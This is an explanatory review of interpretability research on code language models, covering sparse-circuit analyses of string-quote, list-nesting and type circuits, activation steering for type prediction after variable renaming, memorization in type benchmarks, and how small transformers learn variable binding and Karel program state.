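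The models are GPT-2-style transformers, most of them with eight layers and a 256-token context. They were trained on Python code written by two OpenAI models, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive programs. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. The model containing the list and variable-type circuits has about 0.4 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's public download page, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, and most of them are zero.

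### How pruning isolates a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two completions. Most test grammar, such as whether `in` or a colon comes next, depending on whether a loop began with `for` or `while`. At least one depends on names, because the model has to predict from a file's name whether the program will open it for reading or writing.

For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still perform it. The circuit's nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between those nodes. They gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep the task loss low while leaving as few nodes on as possible. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right completion a probability of about 86%.

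Switching a node off means fixing its activation at its average over the training data (mean ablation). The node still contributes this average to later layers, but its contribution no longer depends on the input program.

Mean ablation allows two tests. If the circuit still performs the task when everything outside it is mean-ablated, it is sufficient. If the model fails when only the circuit is mean-ablated, the circuit is necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts both tests on one scale. With m as some measure of performance, such as the logit difference, sufficiency is

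(m(circuit alone) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

and should be close to 1. The necessity score replaces the circuit alone with the model minus the circuit, and should be close to 0. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. A circuit that reaches 3.6 alone scores 0.9 for sufficiency. If the rest of the model manages only 0.2 without it, the necessity score is 0.05.

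Gao and colleagues ran both tests but measured task loss rather than these ratios. Removing the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python equally well.

Activation patching would have missed part of the type circuit. The two programs in each pair give the variable the same name but different initial values. Copying vectors from one program to the other leaves the name unchanged, so the components that match names would seem to do nothing. Mean ablation also removes the name, and the model then fails.

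### Closing a string with the matching quote

Python accepts both `print("hello")` and `print('hello')`, but a string has to end with the kind of quote that began it. The model has single tokens for `("` and `('`, and chooses between `")` and `')`. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to double quotes and another to single quotes.
2. Together they write to two residual channels. One is positive at any opening quote and so marks where the quote is. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
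3. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 looks for the position marked by the first channel and copies the sign from the second.
4. A positive sign raises the score of `")`, and a negative sign raises the score of `')`.

The head finds the quote by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position. It attends most where the two match best. The query is nearly constant here, so the text between the quotes has little effect on where the head attends.

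This is syntax in the narrowest sense. The choice of quote doesn't affect what the program does, and the circuit uses nothing about the string's contents. Closing a string in ordinary use also requires deciding when the string is finished, which the circuit doesn't do because the task doesn't require it.

The circuit is small, but its parts are not exclusive to it. Its two neurons and its attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the quote task uses 9 of them. On ordinary training text, some nodes keep exactly the same meaning as in the quote task and others don't. One of the clearest nodes is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, but Gao and colleagues chose it as an unusually good example.

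### Telling nested lists from flat ones

The model should close the list with `]` after `values = [5, 3` and with `]]` after `values = [[5, 3`. A lone `]` would rarely be right in the nested case, because the model has a separate token for `],`, which it could use to continue the list with another row.

Instead of counting the brackets still open, this model computes an average:

1. Each `[` token writes a signal to three residual channels.
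2. A head in layer 2 attends equally to every token so far and averages that signal. It writes the result to one channel, as an estimate of nesting depth.
3. A head in layer 4 compares the estimate with a threshold. Above the threshold, it raises the score of `]]`.

The threshold comes from an attention sink, a learned constant that takes up part of a head's attention. With a single token whose query-key product is x and a sink of strength s, the token gets a share of *e*^x / (*e*^x + *e*^s). This share is near 0 when x is well below s and near 1 when x is well above it. The depth estimate sets the size of the query, so the head outputs almost nothing until the estimate is large enough.

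Averaging works while lists are short. If each `[` counts as 1 and every other token as 0, the estimate is the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. The examples below use an invented threshold of 0.15:

| Program so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Choice | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 8 | 0.125 | `]` | Yes |
| Short nested list | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | `]]` | Yes |
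| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | No |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` | No |

Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the long nested list has a lower average than the short flat one.

Gao and colleagues predicted two errors from the circuit and then found them in the complete, unpruned model. A stray `[` in a comment made the model close a flat list with `]]`. When they lengthened nested lists, up to about 70 elements, the value in the depth channel fell and the model switched from `]]` to the wrong answer, `]`. Dense models of similar capability made the same error on long lists, so Gao and colleagues conclude that it isn't peculiar to sparse training. This doesn't show that the dense models also take an average, since other ways of estimating depth could fail on long inputs too.

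The choice between `]` and `]]` is syntactic, but the circuit doesn't follow Python's grammar. Python ignores brackets in comments, and the length of a list has no effect on how to close it. The model has learned a quantity that correlates with nesting depth in its training data. A test with only short lists wouldn't reveal the difference.

The diagram of this circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is simplified. A head in layer 3 repeats much of the averaging, and a late feed-forward layer strengthens the result. Gao and colleagues removed both and scaled up the remaining signals to compensate. They say they are "reasonably confident" in this explanation, but "confident" in the one for the quote circuit.

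### Choosing `.add` or `+=`

The type task requires information about a variable:

```python
current = set()
for item in items:
    if item not in seen:
        queue.append(item)
current
```

A set has an `add` method, so `.add` should come next. If the first line were `current = ""`, the variable would hold a string, and `+=` would be correct because it appends text. Both continuations are grammatical in both programs, so a wrong choice would pass the parser. The task tests static semantics because a type checker would flag the wrong choice, and Python would raise an error on reaching the line.

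The two versions differ only in the variable's initial value. The variable is called `current` in both, and the code in between is the same, so the model has to connect the last line with the first.

Matching the two occurrences of `current` wouldn't be enough. Attention heads can't look ahead, so the vector at the first `current` contains nothing about the `set()` that follows it. Gao and colleagues believe that the model gets round this in two steps:

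1. At the `set()` token, a head in layer 4 looks back a short way and copies in the name `current`. That position now holds both the name and the initial value.
2. At the final `current`, a head in layer 6 searches for a position that holds the same name. It finds the `set()` token and copies the information about the value to the end of the program, where it raises the score of `.add`.

This circuit uses seven attention channels across the two heads. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, describes this circuit as harder to explain completely than the quote circuit.

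Only the type circuit depends on where the variable's value came from, but it works by twice finding an earlier position and copying from it, which the quote circuit does once. The bracket average, which belongs to syntax, follows its rule least faithfully of the three. So these circuits provide no evidence that grammar and meaning have separate machinery, or that meaning is always harder for a model to learn.

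The two-step copy also does much less than a type checker. If the program set `current` to `set()` and later to `""`, two positions would hold the name, and the circuit as described doesn't determine which one the head would attend to. If the program contained `current = start`, the model would have to look up `start` as well, and longer chains of assignments would need more steps. Gao and colleagues report no tests of either case. The circuit shows that the model uses a variable's initial value to choose between two tokens, which is a small part of knowing the variable's type.

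### Can pruning find a circuit that isn't there?

Pruning searches a very large number of possible circuits, so it might find one that gives the right answers but isn't the one the model normally uses. Drori (2026) tested this in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, using sparse models trained on short English stories. The main result mostly held up, as the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one.

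But Drori also found a circuit for a nonsensical task, which was to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name in sentences where "he" or "she" belonged. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task. In another experiment, Drori pruned a model 100 times on sentences about two people of opposite sex, where the pronoun had to match the first person. When both people were the same sex, the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on average, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none because they had used the second name as a shortcut.

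Drori mostly set the pruned activations to zero, and acknowledges that mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits. The objection still applies to Gao and colleagues, because a circuit can pass the sufficiency test in the pruned model but play a different role in the full model. They admit that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. That test requires, among other things, that the model still work when each supposedly irrelevant node is given values from arbitrary other programs instead of its average value.

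Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of individual nodes with activation patching. The list circuit has better support than that, because it predicted two unusual errors that the full model then made. They describe no comparable prediction for the type circuit.

### What single weights do

A circuit explains what some weights do on one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has one use that can be described across all of a model's training text. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens at which the model's predictions changed most, and had another language model write short Python functions describing those places.

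A good description covers the places where the weight matters and leaves out the rest. To test this, the researchers removed the weight, then restored it only where the description held, and separately only where it didn't. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it at the words `import` and `from` recovers 0.0009 of that while restoring it everywhere else recovers 0.0001, the description scores 0.9. Descriptions needed a score of 0.75 to pass, on text that the describing model hadn't seen.

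| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | Python | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | English stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | English stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | Mixed text | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and a training set. Python may be easier to describe than English, so the gap between 15.0% and 1.5% could overstate the effect of sparsity. Even in the sparse Python model, most nonzero weights had no reliable description, although about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had one.

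The descriptions were mostly about a single token, such as whether it was a digit. They rarely covered more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and none tracked a state such as being inside an open string. One weight in the quote circuit reduces the chance of a closing quote while a string is still open. The best score for this weight was −0.98 when the description could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when it could also refer to the eight preceding tokens. The same quote mark can open or close a string, so even this simple piece of syntax depends on context.

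Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that their descriptions specify when a weight matters, not what it computes. A weight that depends on a longer stretch of program would also count as uninterpretable, because short functions over nearby tokens can't easily express its role. The percentages also vary by up to about 30 points depending on which model writes the descriptions, although the four models kept the same order.

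### From sparse models to ordinary ones

The method is impractical for large models because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They also chose the three circuits for their apparent simplicity, from 20 tasks that were already simple. To complete real code, a model must choose from its whole vocabulary, often under several constraints at once.

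To study an existing dense model, the researchers trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate each model's vectors into the other's. In one experiment, they gave a dense four-layer model a double-quoted string and changed the quote-type channel in its sparse partner. Carrying this change across the bridge made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment pushed the model towards a colon after `return True`, as if the line had begun with `while`, but the effect was weaker. Both experiments steered the model, so they don't show whether it normally computes its answer the same way.

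Another approach is to make an existing model sparser by training it further. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this to the attention connections of GPT-2 and compared its circuits before and after on two tasks unrelated to code. The overlap in attention patterns was above chance but limited, because the further training reorganised the computation as well as trimming it. Researchers could therefore reasonably look for a two-step copy in CodeLlama when it chooses between `.add` and `+=`, but they would have to test for it there directly.

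## Predicting types when variable and type names change

The set-or-string circuit used an initial value that came before the cursor. The evidence about a variable's type often comes later, after the place where the programmer writes the type down:

```python
def shout(n: ____):
    return n.upper() + "!"
```

The right annotation here is `str`, because numbers have no `upper` method and Python can only join `"!"` to other text. But programmers usually give the name `n` to an integer, so a model that relied on names would answer `int`. When the name and the use agree, a model could get the correct answer from either one.

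Python and TypeScript (JavaScript with types) are gradually typed, so programmers can annotate some variables and leave others unannotated. Type prediction means choosing an annotation for one variable so that the program still passes the type checker, which makes it a test of static semantics. The checker usually accepts several annotations. A good prediction also has to be precise, because `Any` always passes but gives no information about the variable.

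Models with fill-in-the-middle training, such as CodeLlama, can use evidence that follows the gap. The prompt contains everything before the gap, then everything after it, then a marker where the model starts generating the missing piece. By then, it has access to the whole program, including `n.upper()`.

Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Activation Steering for Robust Type Prediction in CodeLLMs*, used this format to investigate why a model that predicts a type correctly often fails after someone renames variables or types in the program. They studied the 1 and 7 billion parameter versions of StarCoderBase, a family of open code language models.

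### Editing a program until the model errs

They started from real Python and TypeScript files that pass a type checker, and kept the annotations that the model predicted correctly. Then they applied semantics-preserving edits at random, one after another, until the prediction was wrong. There were four kinds:

- Rename a function argument everywhere it occurs.
- Delete a type annotation other than the one the model has to predict.
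- Rename a type that the program defines, such as a class called `Point`.
- Rename a built-in type such as `int` by giving it an alias.

If the model never made a mistake, they discarded the program. In one case StarCoderBase-1B correctly annotated an argument called `config` as `dict`, Python's type for a table of keys and values. After the argument became `__tmp0`, the model answered `Repository`, a type it had made up. This is a shortened version of the edited code:

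```python
class KafkaAvroBackend(RepositoryBackend):
    def __init__(self, __tmp0: ____, ...):
        producer_config = get_producer_config(__tmp0)
```

The made-up type may come from the class name `RepositoryBackend` in the first line. Lucchetti and Guha treat the renaming as irrelevant to the answer, and it doesn't change the program's behaviour. But the lines they print only pass the argument to functions annotated `Callable`, which doesn't specify what the functions accept, so nothing in those lines requires a `dict`. Unless the rest of the 70-line file shows the type, the name `config` was the best evidence for it, and a human reader would also have struggled without that name.

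Deleting annotations can also remove evidence about other types. If a program passes `x` to a function whose parameter is annotated `float`, that annotation helps determine the type of `x`. So some of the errors may come from missing information rather than a poor understanding of types.

### Building the steering vector

Each successful attack gives a pair of prompts with the same right answer: the original p⁺, which the model gets right, and the edited p⁻, which it gets wrong. Lucchetti and Guha ran the model on both and saved the residual stream at the last token, the marker that asks for the missing piece. With A_ℓ(p) as the vector at layer ℓ and D as the set of pairs, the steering vector is the mean difference:

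v_ℓ = (1/|D|) Σ (A_ℓ(p⁺) − A_ℓ(p⁻))

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, and two pairs gave differences of (2, −1) and (4, 1). The mean is (3, 0). Averaging tends to cancel whatever varies between the pairs, leaving what they have in common. The real vectors came from about 700 to 2,000 pairs for each set of edits. No type was the right answer for more than 25 pairs in a set, which kept common types such as `str` from dominating.

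To steer the model, they added v_ℓ to the residual stream at the marker in a new edited program. Adding it at one layer worked about as well as adding it at several for the easier edits, but adding it at five adjacent layers was clearly better for the harder ones. They chose layers 10–14 of the 24 in StarCoderBase-1B and layers 19–23 of the 42 in the 7-billion-parameter version.

Lucchetti and Guha interpret the advantage of adding vectors at five layers rather than one as a sign that the model refines its prediction over several layers. A simpler explanation may be that five vectors produce a larger total change. The residual stream carries every addition forward, so by layer 14 it contains all five vectors, and the change is several times larger than with one. Adding a single vector at several times its normal strength would help to distinguish the two explanations.

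### What steering repaired

The model gets every test prompt wrong without steering, so baseline accuracy is zero. The test programs were different from those used to produce the vectors. Each cell gives the percentage of errors that the steering vector corrected, followed by the percentage that a random vector corrected.

| Edits | 1B, Python | 1B, TypeScript | 7B, Python | 7B, TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
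| Rename types | 90 / 10 | 75 / 11 | 84 / 7 | 69 / 7 |
| Remove annotations | 48 / 20 | 41 / 31 | 49 / 11 | 39 / 18 |
| Rename variables | 24 / 17 | 29 / 26 | 20 / 11 | 26 / 9 |
| Rename types and variables | 56 / 13 | 49 / 9 | 56 / 10 | 36 / 5 |
| Rename types, remove annotations | 60 / 11 | 63 / 11 | 59 / 9 | 67 / 5 |
| Rename variables, remove annotations | 39 / 18 | 30 / 22 | 41 / 10 | 27 / 8 |
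| All edits | 36 / 16 | 51 / 11 | 50 / 10 | 40 / 4 |

The random vector carries no information about types, yet it repairs up to 31% of errors, presumably because the correct type was often a close second and almost any disturbance could move it into first place. Lucchetti and Guha suggest instead that the disturbance triggers backup components. Either way, only the steering vector's advantage over the random vector is evidence that it contains anything specific.

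The excess is very large for type renaming but small for variable renaming in StarCoderBase-1B. In Python, the difference between 24% and 17% of 773 prompts is about 54 extra repairs, which is probably more than chance. In TypeScript, the difference between 29% and 26% of 539 prompts could easily be chance. The larger model's excess is clearer, at 9 points in Python and 17 in TypeScript, but the vector still leaves roughly three quarters of the errors uncorrected.

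This pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that the model can infer types from how variables are used and only needs steering to do so. If that were true, steering should work best after arguments are renamed, because renaming removes the clue in the name but leaves the use intact. Instead, it works best after types are renamed, which leaves variable names unchanged. A model that had only learned that variables called `config` are usually `dict` could produce the 90%.

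When the edits renamed both types and variables, steering repaired 56% of the Python errors, which appears to support Lucchetti and Guha more strongly. But some of those programs may have failed because of a renamed type, while the variable whose type the model had to predict kept its name. Separating the results by whether that variable was renamed would be more informative.

### More models, and a problem with the scoring

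The published version, *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2025), added Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and two instruction-tuned models, CodeLlama Instruct 7B and Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B. Each test set had 100 prompts, and no type was the correct answer to more than four of them. In TypeScript, steering corrected 50–60% of errors after all kinds of edit and up to 80% after type renaming. It worked best in the later middle layers of every model, which Lucchetti and Guha take as the location of the mechanism for predicting types. However, this only shows where steering can still change the answer, and the model may have gathered the evidence about the type in earlier layers.

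They also tried putting two solved examples of edited programs in the prompt, which almost always did worse than steering. They conclude that the mechanism is hard to activate by prompting. The comparison is somewhat biased towards steering, because it uses the best steering result for each case but only one style of prompt.

The scoring requires the exact annotation in the original file, but another annotation may also satisfy the type checker. Across 70 combinations of model, language and edit, steering repaired fewer errors where more of the answers scored as wrong passed the checker (r = −0.69). Many of those answers were just less specific than the original, such as `any`, or `dict` where the file had a class called `Config`. The paper states that steering "does not improve type precision".

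This might explain part of the poor result for variable renaming. If a model predicts a vague but valid type when the variable name is unhelpful, there is no type error for the vector to correct. The correlation is across whole test sets, though, so it doesn't establish the cause of any particular failure.

### Transfer between Python and TypeScript

If the vector encoded something about Python's grammar or type names, it should help little in TypeScript. Lucchetti and Guha tested this on StarCoderBase-1B by building the vector from one language and applying it to the other.

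| Edits | Tested on Python: Python vector | Tested on Python: TypeScript vector | Tested on TypeScript: TypeScript vector | Tested on TypeScript: Python vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90% | 85% | 75% | 77% |
| Remove annotations | 48% | 38% | 41% | 36% |
| Rename variables | 24% | 24% | 29% | 20% |
| All edits | 36% | 27% | 51% | 34% |

For type renaming, transfer between languages is nearly as effective as steering within one language, which is how the paper describes transfer in general. With all edits combined, the vector from the other language makes a quarter fewer repairs than the language's own vector in Python and a third fewer in TypeScript. On TypeScript programs with renamed variables, the Python vector did worse than the random vector, which repaired 26%.

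Even so, the result for type renaming is hard to dismiss. The text type is `str` in Python and `string` in TypeScript, so a vector that only raised the scores of Python's type names would not help much in TypeScript. Lucchetti and Guha found similar transfer between the languages in all five models. The models seem to represent something common to both languages, but it could be as general as a signal that the next token should be a type.

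### Steering against fine-tuning

Lucchetti and Guha also fine-tuned StarCoderBase-1B on the correct annotations for the Python programs with renamed types. Within one pass through the data, the fine-tuned model predicted types in new programs as well as the steered model did. But it became much worse at HumanEval. A steering vector can be switched off when the model isn't predicting types, so it doesn't have to affect other tasks.

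The damage is unsurprising because the model was trained only on annotations, and mixing in ordinary code might have prevented much of it. The speed of the improvement does not show what the model learned. It could have begun to use an existing ability, or learned to cope with one artificial kind of edit. The published version omits the experiment, on the grounds that training on the edits would defeat the purpose of studying how models handle unfamiliar code.

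### Names and memory as rival explanations

Most of these models were also trained on the original programs, as Lucchetti and Guha acknowledge, so they may have answered correctly on p⁺ partly because they had memorized the file. Renaming would disrupt that recall, and a vector that made the edited prompt look more like the original might restore it without the model inferring anything about types.

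Memorization can make a large difference to scores on type tasks. *Unmasking the Type Inference Capabilities of LLMs for Java Code Snippets* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could add the missing import statements to short Java programs, for example by deciding which library's `Logger` a program uses. StarCoder2's training data contained all the programs in the usual benchmark, with their answers. On newly generated programs using the same libraries, the F1 score of its 15-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version fell by 66.8%, and GPT-4o's fell by 48.5%. Memorization may not account for the whole drop, because the generated programs are also less natural than the benchmark's, which came from Stack Overflow. But the new programs did contain enough information for the task, since SnR, a conventional tool that infers types from the methods each type offers, still achieved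 about 84% precision and recall.

Names matter a great deal even for models much stronger than StarCoderBase. In *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 64 models on 188 functions from the standard library of Haskell, a strictly typed language. Given a function's code and the types of everything it calls, the models had to work out the function's type. The researchers then replaced every meaningful name with a label such as `T1` or `f1`. Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 55.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most accurate model without names, and from 84.6% to 38.1% for GPT-4o.

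Haskell avoids the scoring problem in Python because each function has one correct type, apart from the choice of labels, so vague but valid answers can't explain the fall in accuracy. The accuracy that remains suggests the models have some ability to work from structure, although a model might also recognise a famous library function from its shape alone. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

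### Does the vector restore reasoning about types?

In 2024, Lucchetti and Guha suspected that the edits stop the model from recognising that it has to predict a type. By 2025 they made a stronger claim, arguing that the model has learned a robust way of predicting types but unfamiliar code fails to trigger it. Steering restores the right answer, which they take as evidence against the other hypothesis they considered, that the model never learned a robust method and relies on surface features of the text.

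The best support for this is that the same vector is added to every prompt. Its source pairs cover many different types, so it can't contain the answer to any particular prompt. When steering changes one wrong answer to `dict` and another to `str`, the difference must come from the model's processing of the edited programs. This is good evidence that the model had information favouring the right type but still gave the wrong one, much as faulty heads in CodeLlama can outweigh sound ones when it closes parentheses. It isn't evidence that the information came from how the program uses the variable, since names the edits left unchanged could have supplied it.

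The weaker interpretation from 2024, that the vector only gets the model back to predicting a type, does not easily explain the `config` example. StarCoderBase-1B's prediction, `Repository`, looks like a type, so the model was apparently already predicting a type but chose the wrong one.

A third possibility is that the mean difference between the original and edited programs includes a signal that the code is ordinary, since the originals come from GitHub and the edited versions contain names like `__tmp0`. Adding this difference might cause later layers to process a strange program like a familiar one, which would help with any skill that unfamiliar text disrupts, including guessing from names. One control would be to build a vector from edited programs that the model still gets right. If that vector repaired as many errors as the first, the effect would have little to do with types in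 particular.

Vectors of this kind can change a model's output without improving its reasoning. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, used mean differences to steer three open code models towards a chosen programming language or library. This often worked even when the prompt asked for the opposite choice.

An average repair rate can also hide cases where steering breaks correct predictions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering effects vary widely between prompts and often go in the wrong direction. Lucchetti and Guha's test sets can't measure this damage, because they contain only prompts that the model already gets wrong. Ait Hou and colleagues' repair for miscounted lists broke more answers than it fixed in one Qwen test, but it would have looked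 like a success on a test set limited to wrong answers.

A more direct test of reasoning would keep the names fixed and change how the program uses the variable:

```python
def f(__tmp0: ____):
    return __tmp0.upper() + "!"

def f(__tmp0: ____):
    return list(__tmp0.keys())
```

If a steered model reliably predicted `str` for the first function and `dict` for the second across many such pairs, its predictions would have to depend on how the code uses the argument. Semantics-preserving edits can't provide this comparison because they don't change how the code uses the variable.

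## How models learn to track variables and program state

Part of the doubt about type prediction arises because StarCoderBase was probably trained on the test programs with their original names, and nobody can list everything else it learned from GitHub. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial programs, so that they know everything in the training text. They can also save copies of the model during training to see which abilities develop first.

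### Following a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on programs of 17 lines. The first 16 lines assign values to variables, and the last asks for the value of one of them. This is a shortened program in the same style:

```
c = 3
m = c
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

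The answer is 8, because `z` gets its value from `q`, `q` gets its value from `b`, and `b` is 8. That takes three steps, and the training programs needed between one and four, in equal proportions. The other lines form distractor chains, which can be separate, like `c` and `m` here, or branch off the chain that leads to the answer. Variables are single letters and values are single digits, so a variable's name doesn't hint at its value.

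Wu and colleagues used activation patching to find out how the model tracks the 8 to the end of the program. They ran the model on a copy of the program with a different digit at the start of the chain, say 5, and substituted vectors from that run into the original run. If substituting a vector made the model answer 5, that vector carried the value. The programs contain several digits, so the model couldn't succeed by copying the only one available.

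Wu and colleagues number heads by layer, so head 6.5 is head 5 in layer 6. In programs whose answer comes after line 2, the value travels roughly like this:

1. At the `8` in `b = 8`, the residual stream holds both the digit and the name `b`.
2. Head 6.5, with some help from head 7.7, copies the value to the `b` in `q = b`.
3. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 do most of the copying further along the chain, to the `q` in `z = q` and beyond.
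4. By layer 10, the value has reached the `z` in the last line.
5. Heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 copy it to the final colon, where the model predicts 8.

The first step resembles the type circuit in OpenAI's sparse model, where the position of `set()` held both the initial value and the name `current`.

Patching the digit shows where the value goes, but not whether the model uses variable names to route it there. To test this, Wu and colleagues found 10 directions in the residual stream that predict the digit on a line and 26 that predict the variable being assigned. The model uses both sets, since swapping only the digit directions between two programs changed the answer as expected 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time.

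This description fits shorter chains best. On four-step programs, patching had no effect after the second line of the chain, perhaps because the value was also travelling by other routes. The model remained accurate on chains of up to 13 steps, as long as the answer wasn't on the first two lines. It has only 12 layers and starts copying around layer 6, so it couldn't follow a 13-step chain by copying one step per layer. Some attention heads may skip several lines at once. The long programs may also be easier than they look, since a 13-step chain leaves only three other lines if the program has the usual 16 assignments.

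Wu and colleagues also tried to read the whole program state, meaning the value of every variable so far, from the vector at the end of each line. The best linear probe got 31% of the assigned variables right and the complete state only 9% of the time. They suggest that the model tracks only the variables relevant to the query. This can't be true of the earlier lines, because the query comes last and attention covers only the current and earlier tokens. The model's computation at `m = c` therefore cannot depend on whether the program later queries `m` or `z`, so the model must copy values along the distractor chains too. More likely, it stores each value beside its own assignment, and no single vector holds them all.

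The task also leaves out much of what makes program state hard to track. In the sample program Wu and colleagues print, each variable gets a value only once. If that is true of every program in the task, the model never has to work out which of two assignments to `x` came last.

### Three phases, and a shortcut that survived

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
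| 0 to 800 | About 12% | The answer is a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | About 56% | The answer is often the digit on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Over 99.9% by the end | How to follow the chain |

The positional shortcut in the second phase works because of how Wu and colleagues generated the programs. To provide convincing distractors, they made long chains more likely to grow than short ones, and long chains tend to start early. During this phase, the model got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on line 1, and about 65% when it was on line 2. Six training runs with different random seeds all went through the same three phases.

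The line-1 shortcut persisted through training. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has two or more steps, the fully trained model moves the digit to the final colon in an early layer, without following the chain. Patching the colon's vector at layer 2 changed the answer in over 80% of line-1 programs throughout the rest of training. The line-2 shortcut did fade, so these shortcuts don't always persist.

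The test programs had the same length as the training programs, so they couldn't reveal the surviving shortcut. Wu and colleagues therefore tried programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The model has a mechanism that works at other lengths, but in these line 1 cases the shortcut still determined its answer. A model can therefore score above 99.9% while using two different processes, only one of which follows the program. For models trained on real code, it's much harder to know which lengths or positions to vary.

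*Assign and Add* (2026) gives a mathematical example of a new ability building on an older one. It analyses a simplified transformer that can already do modular addition, where totals wrap round as on a clock. When a variable replaces one of the numbers in the training examples, a single gradient step of the right size is enough to train the second layer's attention to fetch the variable's value for the sum. The result assumes the model has already learned addition, so it doesn't explain why addition comes first.

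### States that the training text leaves out

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) studies a richer kind of program state. It uses Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid, and keeps five operations: `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. The `move` operation does nothing if there is an obstacle ahead.

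Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs, each with 6 to 10 operations, that control a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. They then trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch to predict the next token, using the architecture of CodeGen, an existing code language model. Each training document contains five pairs of grids followed by a program. The first grid in each pair shows the robot's world before the program runs, and the second shows it afterwards. The documents never show the grid partway through a program.

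Given five new pairs of input and output grids, the trained model wrote a program that produced all five outputs in 92.4% of tests. Its programs were shorter on average than the ones that had generated the grids, so it wasn't just imitating typical training programs.

For the first half of training, accuracy stayed near 10% and the model's output was repetitive. At one point, it responded to every pair of grids with nine `pickMarker` operations. Over the next quarter, its programs became much more varied and it got better at predicting the tokens of the training programs, but accuracy reached only 25%. Accuracy then rose above 90% in the last quarter. Jin and Rinard call the middle phase syntax acquisition and the last phase semantics acquisition.

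The order of learning is less clear than these labels suggest. Without loops or conditions, any sequence of the five operations is a valid program, so there is little grammar to learn. Jin and Rinard also restricted the output to program tokens, which ruled out malformed programs from the start. Because the training programs were random, the grids were probably the best clue to the next operation. Some of the progress in the "syntax" phase may therefore have come from learning what the operations do.

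Jin and Rinard then tested whether the model represents the states between the first grid and the last. They ran each program that the model wrote and, after every operation, recorded the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. They trained probes to predict these from the model's vectors at the same point, averaged over its layers, and scored each probe by the geometric mean of its three accuracies. A linear probe scored 63.2%, and more flexible probes with one and two hidden layers scored 79.1% and 82.3%. In the second half of training, the probes' scores and the accuracy of the programs rose together (R² between 0.82 and 0.90). But this correlation is based on only about ten snapshots, and many things improve together during training.

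The model could have remembered some of these states instead of working them out, such as the state after six operations, which might also be the final grid of a training program. But it had never seen the states after each of the first five operations, because every training program had at least six. For those earlier states, the most flexible probe could still read the robot's direction about 87% to 89% of the time.

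Probes could also predict states that depended on operations the model hadn't written yet. The most flexible probe scored 77.3% when predicting the state two operations ahead. Assuming that the current state won't change would score 75.6%, so the margin is small, although that baseline has the advantage of being given the exact current state.

### Does the probe do the interpreting?

A probe might learn to run Karel programs itself. If the model's vectors recorded only the starting grid and the operations so far, a flexible probe could work out the robot's position from them. Shuffling the labels wouldn't rule this out, because a list of operations wouldn't help a probe predict random labels. To test for this, Jin and Rinard kept the model's vectors and the programs the same but changed what the operations mean.

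They tried two alternative sets of meanings for the robot's operations. One swaps left and right turns. The other reassigns all five operations so that, for example, `turnRight` moves the robot forward and `move` turns it left. They worked out the states that the model's programs would pass through under each alternative, and trained new probes to predict those states from the original vectors. The new probes should do as well as the old ones if the vectors only listed operations, but worse if the vectors represented where the robot really is.

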